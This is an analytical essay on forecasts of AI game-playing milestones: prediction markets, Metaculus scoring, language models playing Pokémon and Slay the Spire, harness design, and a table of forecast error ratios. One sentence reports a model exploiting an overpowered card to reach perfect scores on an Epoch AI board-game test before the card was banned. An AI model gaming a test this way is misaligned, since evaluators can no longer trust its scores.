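Scott Alexander's market on randomly selected games has many more participants. It resolves to "yes" if, in 2028, an AI can play a wide variety of computer games at least as well as an amateur, when neither has practised. The AI must also improve at a rate not too far from the amateur's, though ten times slower is acceptable. Its programmers may spend days, but not months, connecting it to each game, and it must succeed in more than half of the games.

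The price of Manifold's market *Will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games* fell overall from January 2025 to April 2026, although it sometimes rose between the dates in the table.

| Source and date | Price | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, January 2025 | 65% | 396 |
| Manifold, August 2025 | 59% | 460 |
| Manifold, December 2025 | 57% | 468 |
| Manifold, March 2026 | 51% | 539 |
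| Manifold, April 2026 | 47% | 551 |

The passage of time, rather than growing pessimism, can explain most of the fall. In January 2025, four years remained until the end of 2028, and a price of 65% implied a 35% chance of no success by then. With a constant hazard rate, the chance of no success in the 2.7 years left in April 2026 would be 0.35^(2.7/4), or 49%. The price should therefore have fallen to 51% if nobody had succeeded and traders had learned nothing else.

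Prices can also move for reasons unrelated to games. When the price rose at one point in 2025, a trader guessed that AI optimists had more mana to bet because another market, on AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad, had just paid out.

Traders also disagree about what the criteria mean. They have asked whether the AI must play in real time, and whether its harness may supply a list of enemies' coordinates instead of the screen image. One pointed out that "amateur" could mean either a seven-year-old or an adult who has played similar games for thousands of hours. These details could decide the outcome. In 2025 a trader estimated that a shooting game requires reactions within about 300 milliseconds, while language models were taking tens of seconds per move in Pokémon. Three Claude Opus 4.6 agents that share a Manifold account also considered real-time play the hardest part and put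 the chance at 30–40%.

Later evidence is more favourable on learning than on speed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports a score of 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive games. Those games are turn-based, so they don't test reaction time.

### A game inside a question about general AI

One of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus depends partly on Montezuma's Revenge. Anthony (2020) asked when the first weakly general AI system would be devised, tested and publicly announced. To qualify, a single system must pass a form of Turing test, interpret ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT (an American university admissions test) and learn Montezuma's Revenge. It must explore all 24 rooms of the game after less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen image and the standard controls. That limit equals 21.6 million frames,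 less than half as many as the 2016 program with exploration bonuses used to reach 15 rooms.

A question with several conditions resolves only when the last one is met. If four conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of being met by some date, the chance of all four being met by then would be about 6%. The game condition is especially likely to be met last, because a company selling a chatbot has little reason to train it on an Atari game. According to Blockchain News, the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that only the Atari condition remained.

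During 2025, the crowd's date moved later even as language models improved. In February, when 1,591 people had forecast, the Metaculus median was in 2026. It was 7 February 2027 in June, 16 April 2027 in September and 17 October 2027 in October, so it moved eight months later in four months. Metaculus doesn't ask users for their reasons, so the game condition may explain only part of this delay.

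The same condition could also cause the question to resolve suddenly. If the other conditions are met, a small team could settle the question by training a suitable model on one old game, without making AI any more general. Resolution would then depend mostly on whether anyone tries. In 2022, a highly ranked forecaster quoted by Alexander was already more concerned about whether any AI would take all these tests than about whether one could.

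Earlier changes in the date had more to do with general progress in AI. Alexander found that the median began at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, rose, and then dropped sharply around April 2022. That month Google published PaLM, a larger language model, and in May DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could chat, control a robot arm and play Atari games. Alexander was unimpressed by the forecasts, because if the 2023 estimate was right, the one from three years earlier was off by 25 years.

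People who read only the title can easily miss the game condition. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was based on the Metaculus question and stood at 29% in March 2025. One trader bet 500 mana on "no", citing Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a single system.

### How resolved game questions turned out

Three yes-or-no questions on Metaculus show how well the crowd forecast AI's performance in games. The first, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015), was about Go. The second was about AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, and the third was *Will AI defeat human in the 2017 Angry Birds challenge?* (Metaculus, 2016).

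| Question | Final crowd forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program beats a Go professional in 2016 | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | 64% | yes | 0.13 |
| Program beats people at Angry Birds in 2017 | 60% | no | 0.36 |

The mean Brier score of 0.17 is better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time, but scoring only final forecasts makes the crowd look more accurate than it was while the questions were open. The first question was open for 70 days, and DeepMind had not yet announced the Fan Hui match during the first 36. If the forecast was 20% on those days and 90% afterwards, its average daily Brier score was 0.33.

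Three other questions asked for a date or a score. In Metaculus' *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat*, about StarCraft II, 258 forecasters gave a median date of 8 August 2019 and a lower quartile of 29 January. Metaculus resolved the question as 24 January, the day DeepMind announced AlphaStar's wins and five days before the lower quartile. Using the date of the match against MaNa would have made the resolution date five weeks earlier.

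The crowd made the opposite error with Montezuma's Revenge, forecasting scores that were too high. In early 2021, 42 people forecast the highest score by a program without special knowledge of the game, as of January 2022. Their median in Metaculus' *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) was 80,950 points, and the result was 43,791. For February 2023, the median of 35 people in Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) was 1.08 million, and the result was again 43,791.

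This was also the lowest score on the second question's scale, which suggests that it was already the record and that nobody beat it in two years. The scale may have encouraged high forecasts, because it ran in equal steps from 43,800 to 1.5 million. A forecaster who spread her probability evenly along it would have had a median of about 770,000.

If a crowd is calibrated, half of all results fall between the quartiles of its forecasts. None of these three did, though that would happen by chance one time in eight.

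A fourth question is better evidence of stale forecasts. Metaculus' *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (2019) closed on 30 November 2023 without a success. In the final forecast, its 154 forecasters put 84.9% on later dates but still gave a 15% chance to the preceding four years, when no such win had happened.

### Accuracy on AI questions in general

These questions are too few to measure the crowd's skill, so analysts have looked at its record on AI as a whole. In *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors*, Grilo (2023) compared the site's yes-or-no forecasts with Laplace's rule. For each question, he counted how many earlier questions in the same categories had resolved as yes, and used the rule to turn that count into a probability. He then averaged the Brier scores over the time each question was open.

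He scored two versions of the crowd's forecast. The Community Prediction was at the time a median weighted towards recent forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to users with good records and adjusted for common biases.

| Forecast | Brier score, AI questions | Brier score, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 0.248 | 0.247 |
| Community Prediction | 0.210 | 0.127 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.160 | 0.122 |

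The Metaculus Prediction therefore beat Laplace's rule by 0.088 on AI questions and by 0.125 on all questions. Alexander reported these gaps as 0.88 and 1.25, ten times too large. A gap of 1.25 is impossible, because a Brier score can't exceed 1. The AI gap is 70% of the overall gap, though he described it as about half. For the Community Prediction, the AI gap is about a third of the overall gap, at 0.038 compared with 0.120.

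Laplace's rule was a weak baseline here. It ignored the content of each question and scored about the same as predicting 50% every time. The AI scores cover only 64 questions, or 56 for Laplace's rule, compared with well over a thousand overall. Many of the AI questions concerned company strategy, funding or laws. The category closest to game forecasts, "AI Milestones", had just seven questions. On these, the Community Prediction scored 0.219, worse than Laplace's 0.200, while the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.091.

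AI may be harder to predict than other subjects. Alexander suggested two other explanations: Metaculus may choose harder questions about AI, or its users may know less about AI than about other topics. The scores give some support to the second. Giving more weight to users with good records improved the score by 0.050 on AI questions but by only 0.005 on all questions, as one would expect if skill varied more among the people forecasting AI.

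The site's own analysis, Metaculus (2023), makes a good case that the AI questions were harder. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.21 on events with a 70% chance, because three in ten of them don't happen. The Community Prediction scored 0.207 on 64 AI questions, and a simulation that assumed perfect calibration produced a worse score nearly a quarter of the time. The result is therefore consistent with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to establish it. The analysis also gave the Metaculus Prediction a score of 0.182, worse than Grilo's figure of 0.160. Using the worse score would cut the Metaculus Prediction's lead over Laplace's rule on AI to 0.066.

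The crowd did better on 88 AI questions that asked for a date or a number. Metaculus rescaled each question's range from 0 to 1 and found an average CRPS of 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly over the range. That is another weak baseline, since most people can rule out part of the range. Peter Mühlbacher, who worked on the analysis, added that the crowd had been overconfident on the questions where it did worst.

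Newer studies mostly compare human forecasters with AI ones. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) found that Metaculus' professional forecasters were still beating individual bots in May 2026, but the comparison covers questions on many subjects. The 2023 scores therefore remain the best evidence on AI questions. Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction, the better of the two crowd forecasts, in November 2024, so the game dates from 2025 all come from the Community Prediction.

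## Commercial games played by language models in 2025 and 2026

Several of the crowd's open questions, such as those on Portal 2 and on randomly selected games, depend on how well general-purpose models can play. AlphaGo, AlphaStar and Agent57 played only the games that DeepMind had trained them on. The language models that have played commercial games since 2025 also write software and answer questions, and they usually get no training on the game they play. They choose every action themselves, unlike the models that write StarCraft bots.

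A language model plays a game through a harness, software that turns its replies into button presses or mouse clicks. The harness also stores notes for the model, because a game may last tens of thousands of steps and the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Some harnesses also supply a map, a route-finding program, or a tool that calculates the result of a move. A better harness can therefore bring a milestone forward even if the model stays the same.

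### Pokémon with more and less help

In Pokémon Red and Blue, two nearly identical games from 1996, the player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures and wins a series of battles. The games wait for each button press, so playing slowly is not a disadvantage. Language models struggle more with finding their way around and remembering what they have already tried.

In February 2025 Anthropic began a public stream called Claude Plays Pokémon, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted Pokémon Red. The harness gave the model screenshots, some data from the game's memory, a place for notes and a tool for walking to a chosen point on the screen. Claude got lost for days at a time and did not finish the game.

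Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, using a harness built by Joel Zhang, an independent developer. The harness gave Gemini a text map of where it had been and let it call on extra copies of itself to plan routes and solve puzzles. Zhang warned against using the result to compare the two models, because they had different tools and information. Google reported that the run took 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness. It also reported that a second run, with the finished harness, took about half as long.

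Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red a year later, in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. In June, Claude Fable finished FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, in about 50 hours of play.

Suppose a forecaster in February 2025 expected a language model to finish Pokémon Red or Blue in one year. If the forecast allowed any harness, its error ratio is about 0.2, based on Gemini's run. If the forecast covered only Claude with its own harness, the ratio is about 1.2. The harness doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two companies' models also differed in skill. Isolating the harness's effect would require running the same model in both harnesses. Gemini's two runs come closer to that, although luck may have helped the second one.

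### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In mid-January 2026, before either Claude model had finished a Pokémon game, Cotra published ten predictions on Planned Obsolescence about what AI would be able to do by 31 December. In each of five categories, including playing games, she gave one task a roughly 80% chance and a harder one roughly 20%.

The 80% task was to match or beat a typical ten-year-old at Pokémon or another video game of about the same difficulty. The model could not be fine-tuned for the task, and its harness had to be generic and provide no more "hand-holding" than the one in Claude Plays Pokémon.

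The 20% task was to win Slay the Spire 2, a card game that had not yet come out, about as often as a top player. Again, the harness had to be generic and the model could not be fine-tuned for the game, but it would get some time to learn, as a person would. Cotra also assumed that the model had not seen guides to the game during training. If it had, a similarly complicated game with a later release date would replace Slay the Spire 2.

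When the cost of running a model was in doubt, she assumed a budget similar to what a person would be paid for the same task. If a task was too expensive to test directly, she would rely on the judgement of friends who knew current AI well.

Cotra scored the predictions on 13 August, with a lot of help from Fable and another model, Sol. She counted the Pokémon task as done, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.04. Opus 4.7 had taken months, but Fable's 50 hours did not seem far from what a ten-year-old would need. Her post doesn't describe Fable's harness, although the forecast's conditions make it important.

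She also compared how much computation the child and the model would use. She put a child's brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a leading model at perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token (a word or part of a word). By these figures, one second of the child's thinking equals 2,500 tokens, and 50 hours equals 450 million tokens. Cotra concluded that Claude learned the game significantly more efficiently than a child would.

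That conclusion is less well supported than her verdict on the forecast. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, and the comparison ignores the computing power used to train Fable. Pokémon is also one of the most written-about games, so Fable's training data probably included a great deal about it. The conditions for the Pokémon task allowed this, while those for Slay the Spire 2 were meant to rule it out.

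The table gives her verdicts on all ten tasks in mid-August.

| Category | 80% task | 20% task |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | done | not done |
| Organizing events | unclear | not done |
| Making videos | close | not done |
| Designing games | probably done | not done |
| Mathematics | done | arguably done |

Cotra estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, an error ratio of 0.67 to 0.77. The table's support for this estimate depends on the hazard rate. If the rate is constant, her probabilities imply that AI should have completed 3.7 of the ten tasks by 13 August. It had completed four, counting the doubtful ones in game design and mathematics, so it was almost exactly on schedule.

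If the hazard rate instead rose steadily from zero in January, she should have expected only 2.6 tasks by that date. Her forecasts would have given four tasks if everything had happened 37% faster, which is within her range. A rising rate is more natural to assume when models are improving quickly, so her estimate is reasonable. But it relies on ten tasks, some with debatable verdicts, and a difference of 1.4 tasks could easily be chance.

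Cotra also pointed out that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. A year earlier she had made the opposite error, overestimating 2025 progress on nearly every benchmark she forecast.

### Slay the Spire and its sequel

In Slay the Spire, the player starts each attempt, or *run*, with a small, weak deck of cards and uses it to fight increasingly dangerous enemies along a chosen route up a tower. Winning fights earns new cards, but a card that helps early on may be useless against the final boss. The game deals cards and rewards at random, so good players lose some runs and a single run is weak evidence of skill.

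The sequel came out in early access (on sale but unfinished) on the date announced in Mega Crit's *Slay the Spire 2 Releases in Early Access on March 5, 2026!* (2026). When Cotra scored her forecasts in August, a project called Agentic STS had won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. Its harness was highly optimized for the game, so even a better result might not have counted. Six wins in only ten runs are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

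*How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Ou and Chen, 2026) provided much better evidence in October by introducing SpireClimb, a test by the research group Epoch AI. The model has to click the right things on the screen and play for long stretches without help. Six months earlier, leading models had struggled to win at all. The best now won over 90% of runs of the first Slay the Spire game at its easiest setting, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

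At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs and Astra 17%, while the other models won almost none. The researchers also tested models on the sequel, because the first game is nearly a decade old and models have a lot of information about it. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's. Prior knowledge of the first game therefore can't be the only reason for the models' success.

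Programs trained specifically for these games do far better. *Amber Eye*, by the programmer 8e9f, describes an engine that trained for about a month on a desktop computer, playing 13.8 million games. It then won 90 of 100 runs with one of the first game's characters at the hardest setting. In *AlphaDefect*, Chen, Yu and Komiyama (2026) trained a network for each of six characters in the sequel. The networks won 68% to 80% of runs, with some search in the hardest fights.

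| Player | First game, hardest setting | Sequel, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Top human players | about 85% | about 95% |
| Program trained on the game | 90% (one character) | 68–80% |
| Best general model | 20% | 35% |
| Runs uploaded by players of all levels | – | 11–20% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because Mega Crit keeps changing the sequel and the tests used different versions. The differences are still large enough to show that the date of a Slay the Spire milestone depends on which kinds of AI count. A program has already matched top human players at the first game, at least with one character, but no general model has come close at the hardest setting.

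### Has the 20% forecast been met?

On the public evidence, no system has reached this milestone. AlphaDefect does not count because it learned from at least 1.3 billion decisions per character, equivalent to about 1.6 million runs. Astra is eligible if it had not studied guides to the sequel, but it wins only about a third of its runs, while top players win nearly all of theirs.

However, the target has become easier. The January text, as republished on the Effective Altruism Forum, set the target as a top player and did not limit practice time. In August, Cotra described it as matching "a top player who's been playing for 50 hours". The 95% win rate presumably comes from people with far more than 50 hours of practice, so it is too high a standard for the August version. But a talented player with 50 hours should still do much better than the average person uploading runs, and Astra's lead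 over that average is modest, so it would be surprising if 35% were enough.

The forecast doesn't specify a difficulty setting, which is its biggest gap. Top players should win nearly every run at the easiest setting, and the best models may too. Astra's 98% win rate in the first game would probably count as comparable to a top player's at that setting. A forecaster who wanted to mark the prediction true could argue that the sequel's easiest setting is enough. The hardest setting is a more sensible choice because it can still separate top players from competent ones.

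The practice condition is also hard to apply. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that leading models did not improve over 30 playthroughs of the board game Earthborne Rangers. Newer models scored better than older ones only because they started at a higher level. Fifty hours of practice might therefore add little to a model's score in Slay the Spire 2, while a person would improve a lot. Cotra thought practice would probably raise the models' win rate, but not to that of a top player.

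Later results on the board game were harder to interpret. Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's list of that researcher's reports. Epoch AI then banned the card. Anyone with a forecast on that test would care a lot whether scores from before or after the ban count.

If no model succeeds by 31 December, Cotra's 20% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.04, the same as her Pokémon forecast. If one succeeds in the last few weeks, the score will be 0.64.

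### How much help a harness may give

Cotra required a "generic" harness, but no sharp line separates generic harnesses from specialized ones. Almost everyone would accept a harness that stores notes, while a tool that lists the best moves would clearly defeat the purpose. Many kinds of help fall between these two, and their effect is hard to judge without testing.

Chen and colleagues measured some of these effects in their own system. The game's software gave AlphaDefect the damage each card would do and the health the player would lose by ending the turn, both of which a person could work out from the screen. When they removed these calculations, the win rate with one character fell by 8.3 percentage points. When they removed the identities of cards, enemies and other items, the network won no runs. The effects would probably differ for a language model, which can already do arithmetic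 and read card names, but the experiment shows that supplying calculations alone can noticeably change a win rate.

Balatro, a card game based on poker hands, raises the same question. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* reported that the bot, which combined Astra with Python tools for numerical work, repeatedly beat the game's hardest difficulty. The harness could count as generic because Python is a general programming language. But much of the skill in Balatro is estimating what a hand will score, which people normally have to do without a computer.

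Some forecasting questions draw the line explicitly. Manifold's *LLM agent is able to reliably beat Slay the Spire 2* asks about a language model winning three runs in a row at the lowest difficulty before the end of 2027. The model may take notes and build tools that summarize the state of the game, but it may not use a solver to choose its moves. Reloading a saved game to undo a mistake is also forbidden. The market's creator wants the model to have more than a 75% chance of such a streak, which requires winning about 91% of individual runs, because

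0.91³ ≈ 0.75

The price was 42% in May 2026. The SpireClimb results suggest this was too low, since a model that wins 35% of runs at the hardest setting should win far more at the easiest.

Another solution is to test every model in the same harness and report the harness alongside the score. ARC Prize did this for Astra's result on its unfamiliar interactive games. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it keeps, and the test cost about $26,000. A forecaster can extrapolate more safely from a series of such scores than from a list of record runs in different harnesses, because differences between the scores mostly reflect differences between the models.

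Even with a good harness, performance in one game doesn't reliably predict performance in another. Astra had finished Portal in 24 hours, but it stalled in Minecraft, an open-ended game of exploring and building. In a 141-hour test, it got further than any other AI system had, then spent several hours farming potatoes after a monster blew it up, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. One run is weak evidence, but recovering from a setback is a different skill from solving puzzles in a fixed order.

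### Musk's League of Legends challenge

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk wrote that he wanted to see whether Grok 5, the next language model from his company xAI, could beat the best human League of Legends team in 2026 (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*). In League of Legends, as in Dota 2, two teams of five fight in real time to destroy each other's base.

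Musk set three conditions, according to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025). Grok would have to watch the game through a camera, with no better than normal human vision. It could not react or click faster than an average person. It would also have to learn the game by reading and experimenting.

The limits on vision and speed address the main complaints about AlphaStar's matches in December 2018. They may put Grok at a disadvantage, since professionals react and click faster than average people. Language models would also have to become much faster, because those that played Pokémon in 2025 took tens of seconds per move.

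The learning condition is much looser. "Experimenting" could mean a few dozen practice games or millions of games of self-play, the method OpenAI used for Dota 2 in 2019. Reaching professional level after only a few dozen games would be astonishing. Forecasters would need to know which Musk meant, how many games the teams would play, and whether Grok could use all the game's characters.

The professional team T1, which had won the 2025 world championship, accepted at once. Sheep Esports (2025) also reported that Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, had replied "Let's Discuss". The well-known player Yiliang Peng promised to shave his head if he lost to Grok. Nobody had set a date for a match.

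As of early December 2026, no match is known to have taken place. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) reported in November 2025 that xAI was expected to launch Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. In November 2026 Musk was still predicting what the model would achieve within the next few months. T1 is also no longer the obvious opponent. *Faker và T1 chính thức bị loại khỏi CKTG 2026* (Khả Văn, 2026) reported that T1 lost its world championship semifinal 3–1 to BLG on 9 November, which guaranteed a new champion.

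Musk gave no probability, so his challenge can't be scored as a forecast. Someone forecasting a Grok victory in 2026 would have had to multiply the chance of a match by the chance of Grok winning it. If both were 30%, the chance of a victory would be 9%. If no match took place, the answer would be "no", but this would provide no evidence about Grok's ability to play. A question about that ability would have to be voided if there was no match.

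## What the cases share in size and direction of error

The error ratio is the actual wait divided by the forecast wait, which lets us compare a chess forecast from 1957 with a Pokémon forecast from 2026. The table below pools 38 dated forecasts, 27 finished and 11 open. Waits are in years, and ≥ marks the minimum for an open forecast.

The forecasts came in different forms, so the table follows some conventions. "Within ten years" and "more than ten years" both count as ten, and a range counts as its midpoint. Where Brundage and Cotra gave a probability for a deadline, the forecast wait is the median that a constant hazard rate implies. The 2016 survey entries come from respondents who named years. Each crowd entry is the earliest known median from at least ten forecasters.

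| Made | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Error ratio | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Chess champion | 10 | 39.5 | 4.0 | judgement |
| 1968 | John McCarthy | Beat David Levy at chess | 10 | 21 | 2.1 | judgement |
| 1982 | Monty Newborn | Chess champion | 5 | 15 | 3.0 | judgement |
| 1982 | Michael Valvo | Chess champion | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | judgement |
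| 1982 | Dan and Kathe Spracklen | Chess champion | 15 | 15 | 1.0 | judgement |
| 1982 | Ken Thompson | Chess champion | over 20 | 15 | under 0.75 | judgement |
| 1986 | David Levy | Chess champion | 8 | 11 | 1.4 | trend |
| 1988 | Garry Kasparov | Beat a chess grandmaster | over 12 | 0.8 | under 0.1 | judgement |
| 1989 | Hans Berliner | Chess champion | 3 | 8.2 | 2.7 | judgement |
| 1989 | 43 experts | Chess champion | 11 | 8 | 0.7 | poll |
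| 1990 | Jim Adams | Chess champion | 4 | 7.2 | 1.8 | judgement |
| 1990 | Ray Kurzweil | Chess champion | 8 | 7 | 0.9 | trend |
| 1990 | Deep Thought team | Chess champion | 2 | 7 | 3.5 | trend |
| 1993 | Robert Hyatt | Chess champion | 22 | 4 | 0.2 | judgement |
| 1997 | Piet Hut | Go champion | over 100 | 20 | 0.2 | judgement |
| 1997 | Darren Cook | Beat John Tromp at Go | 13 | 14 | 1.1 | judgement |
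| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | Go champion | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | judgement |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | Go champion | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | trend |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | Go without a handicap | 10 | 1.4 | 0.1 | judgement |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom | Go champion | 10 | 2.9 | 0.3 | trend |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling | Go champion | 5 | 2.3 | 0.5 | judgement |
| 2016 | Expert survey | Poker | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | poll |
| 2016 | Expert survey | All Atari games | 10 | 3.7 | 0.4 | poll |
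| 2016 | Expert survey | Explaining moves | 10 | 6.4 | 0.6 | poll |
| 2016 | Expert survey | Angry Birds | 4 | ≥10.5 | ≥2.6 | poll |
| 2016 | Expert survey | StarCraft II from video | 5 | ≥10.5 | ≥2.1 | poll |
| 2016 | Expert survey | Atari after 20 minutes | 5 | ≥10.5 | ≥2.1 | poll |
| 2016 | Expert survey | Go from few games | 8.5 | ≥10.5 | ≥1.2 | poll |
| 2016 | Expert survey | Random new game | 10 | ≥10.5 | ≥1.05 | poll |
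| 2017 | Miles Brundage | Montezuma's Revenge | 0.58 | 1.38 | 2.4 | judgement |
| 2017 | Miles Brundage | Beat a StarCraft professional | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | judgement |
| 2018 | Metaculus | Montezuma's Revenge | 0.83 | ≥7.25 | ≥8.7 | crowd |
| 2019 | Korzekwa's colleagues | StarCraft II from video | 2 | ≥7.8 | ≥3.9 | poll |
| 2024 | Metaculus | Montezuma's Revenge in 30 minutes | 0.62 | ≥1.98 | ≥3.2 | crowd |
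| 2025 | Metaculus | Portal 2 | 3.65 | ≥1.9 | ≥0.5 | crowd |
| 2025 | Metaculus | Angry Birds | 0.29 | ≥1.14 | ≥3.9 | crowd |
| 2026 | Ajeya Cotra | Pokémon at a child's level | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.0 | judgement |
| 2026 | Ajeya Cotra | Slay the Spire 2 | 3 | ≥0.9 | ≥0.3 | judgement |

The table omits individual answers to the 1989 poll and later rounds of the 2016 survey, to avoid counting people or questions twice. It also omits the Dutch board-game lists, which gave a level for a fixed year instead of a date for each milestone.

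### The median and the spread

The median ratio of the finished forecasts is 1.0. The Dutch lists also contain six forecasts that someone would solve a then-unsolved game. Four came true before the deadline and two after it, and adding all six leaves the median at 1.0. Large errors in both directions cancel out in the median, so a value of 1.0 doesn't mean that a typical forecast was accurate.

For the finished forecasts, the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithms of the ratios is 0.44, a spread of about a factor of 2.8 (10^0.44). If the logarithms follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the ratios should lie within that factor of the centre. 19 of the 27 are within that factor of the median, between 0.36 and 2.8.

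Including the open forecasts raises both figures. The second row of this table comes from fitting a bell curve to all the logarithms, treating each open forecast as an unknown value above its minimum.

| Forecasts included | Number | Median ratio | Standard deviation of log₁₀ | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 27 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| Finished and open | 38 | 1.4 | 0.55 | 3.6 |

The Kaplan–Meier method, which assumes no particular curve, gives a similar median of 1.5. Much of the increase comes from the five open milestones in the 2016 survey. The survey was about feasibility, but the minimums for these milestones measure the wait for a public demonstration. Without those five, the fitted median is about 1.2. The evidence that game milestones come late is therefore stronger for demonstrations than for feasibility, where it is fairly weak.

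### Which methods did best

The typical miss in the next table is the median factor by which the forecast and actual waits differed. A forecast of three times the actual wait counts the same as a forecast of one third of it.

| Method | Finished | Open | Typical miss, finished | Typical miss, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Expert polls | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | at least 1.8 |
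| Individual judgement | 18 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Crowds | 0 | 4 | – | at least 3.5 |

Trend extrapolation has the best record, but five cases are too few to establish that it is the best method. Two of the five, the Deep Thought team's and Bostrom's, missed by a factor of more than three. Forecasters who used more than one method provide better evidence. Levy's 1986 extrapolation missed by three years, while the forecast he made from his own judgement in 1989 missed by 17 years. Brundage's Atari extrapolations were also more accurate than the forecasts he based on other people's opinions.

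Taking the median of a poll limits the effect of extreme answers. Answers to the 1989 chess poll ranged from 1994 to "never", and the median was three years too late. But combining forecasts can't correct a mistake that most respondents share, such as assuming that somebody will keep working on Angry Birds.

The crowd's poor result is partly an artefact, because three of its four forecasts put milestones less than a year away when no large laboratory was known to be pursuing them, and many users hadn't updated their answers. Only one crowd date question in the earlier cases has resolved. It was about StarCraft II, and the final median was only about six months too late.

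### Are forecasters always too optimistic?

Among the finished forecasts, ten milestones came clearly later than predicted, ten came clearly earlier, and seven had ratios between 0.9 and 1.1. These results contradict the common belief that AI forecasters always expect progress too soon. The median ratio is 1.4 for chess and 0.5 for Go, so someone who knew only one of these games would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

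Short forecasts tended to be too short and long ones too long. Ten finished forecasts gave waits of five years or less, and their median ratio is 1.65. The other 17 gave waits of eight years or more, and their median ratio is 0.75. This pattern is useful to know, although part of it is arithmetic, since a person who names too short a wait is more likely to be in the first group and to have a ratio above 1.

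The median error was just over two years for short-horizon forecasts and five years for long-horizon ones. Relative to the length of the wait, however, the short-horizon forecasts were slightly worse, typically off by a factor of 2.0, compared with 1.6 for the long-horizon ones.

### Do experts beat outsiders?

For chess, the 1993 Usenet discussion can be roughly compared with the expert poll taken four years earlier. In the discussion, Phelps expected a program of world-champion class in early 1994. Other participants, excluding Hyatt, predicted the champion would lose in 1996, 2003, 2008 or 2020, and one said a match would never happen. The median of these six answers falls between 2003 and 2008. The experts' median was about 2000, closer to the actual date of 1997, even though they had less evidence.

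Individual experts did not have the same advantage. Hyatt had written a champion program, yet his range of 2010–2020 was less accurate than most of the other answers. Paul Hsieh guessed 1996, which was only a year off, but he was willing to bet that the winner would not be Deep Blue. In Go, Coulom, who had invented the leading method, and Bostrom, a philosopher, both expected a wait of about ten years.

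Knowing a field well may still help a forecaster choose what to extrapolate. Brundage noticed that he had done better on Atari, which he followed closely, than on speech recognition, where he had relied on an optimistic expert. He decided to limit future forecasts to subjects he had spent time understanding.

### What caused the largest misses

Simon and Newell had no measurable trend to extend, and Hut did not use one for Go. Coulom and Bostrom had a trend, but it reflected the work of small teams, and Google's money, staff and computing power then changed the rate of progress.

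Angry Birds is the clearest case of a milestone that no leading laboratory is known to have attempted. In a comment on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, Levermore guessed that top laboratories would have had a 40–50% chance of achieving two of four milestones if they had started work on them a year earlier. The four were Angry Birds, Atari after 20 minutes, Go from few games and folding laundry. He spent less than 15 minutes on the estimate and gave it little weight, but it shows how much a judgment of the experts' forecasts can depend on whether anyone attempts the milestones.

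Some open milestones also have conditions much stricter than their headlines suggest. For example, programs have mastered Montezuma's Revenge, but none is known to have learned it in half an hour. A forecaster who reads only the headline may predict when the easier achievement will happen.

These causes don't explain every large miss. Newborn, Berliner and the Deep Thought team worked in computer chess, could see programs improving, and still expected victory too soon. Psychologists have found a similar bias in ordinary work, where people are often quite good at estimating how long a project will take unless they are directly involved in it. Kasparov expected computers to win later than they did, although programs' ratings had been rising for years.

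Explanations like these are also easy to find afterwards. Feng-hsiung Hsu expected the wrong method to succeed at Go, but nobody looks for the cause of that error because he got the date almost exactly right.

### How far to trust the table

The 27 finished forecasts depend on only 12 events. Deep Blue's match against Kasparov settled 12 of the forecasts, and AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie settled five. If Kasparov had lost to a machine five years later than he did, the same chess forecasts would have had a median ratio of 2.0 instead of 1.4.

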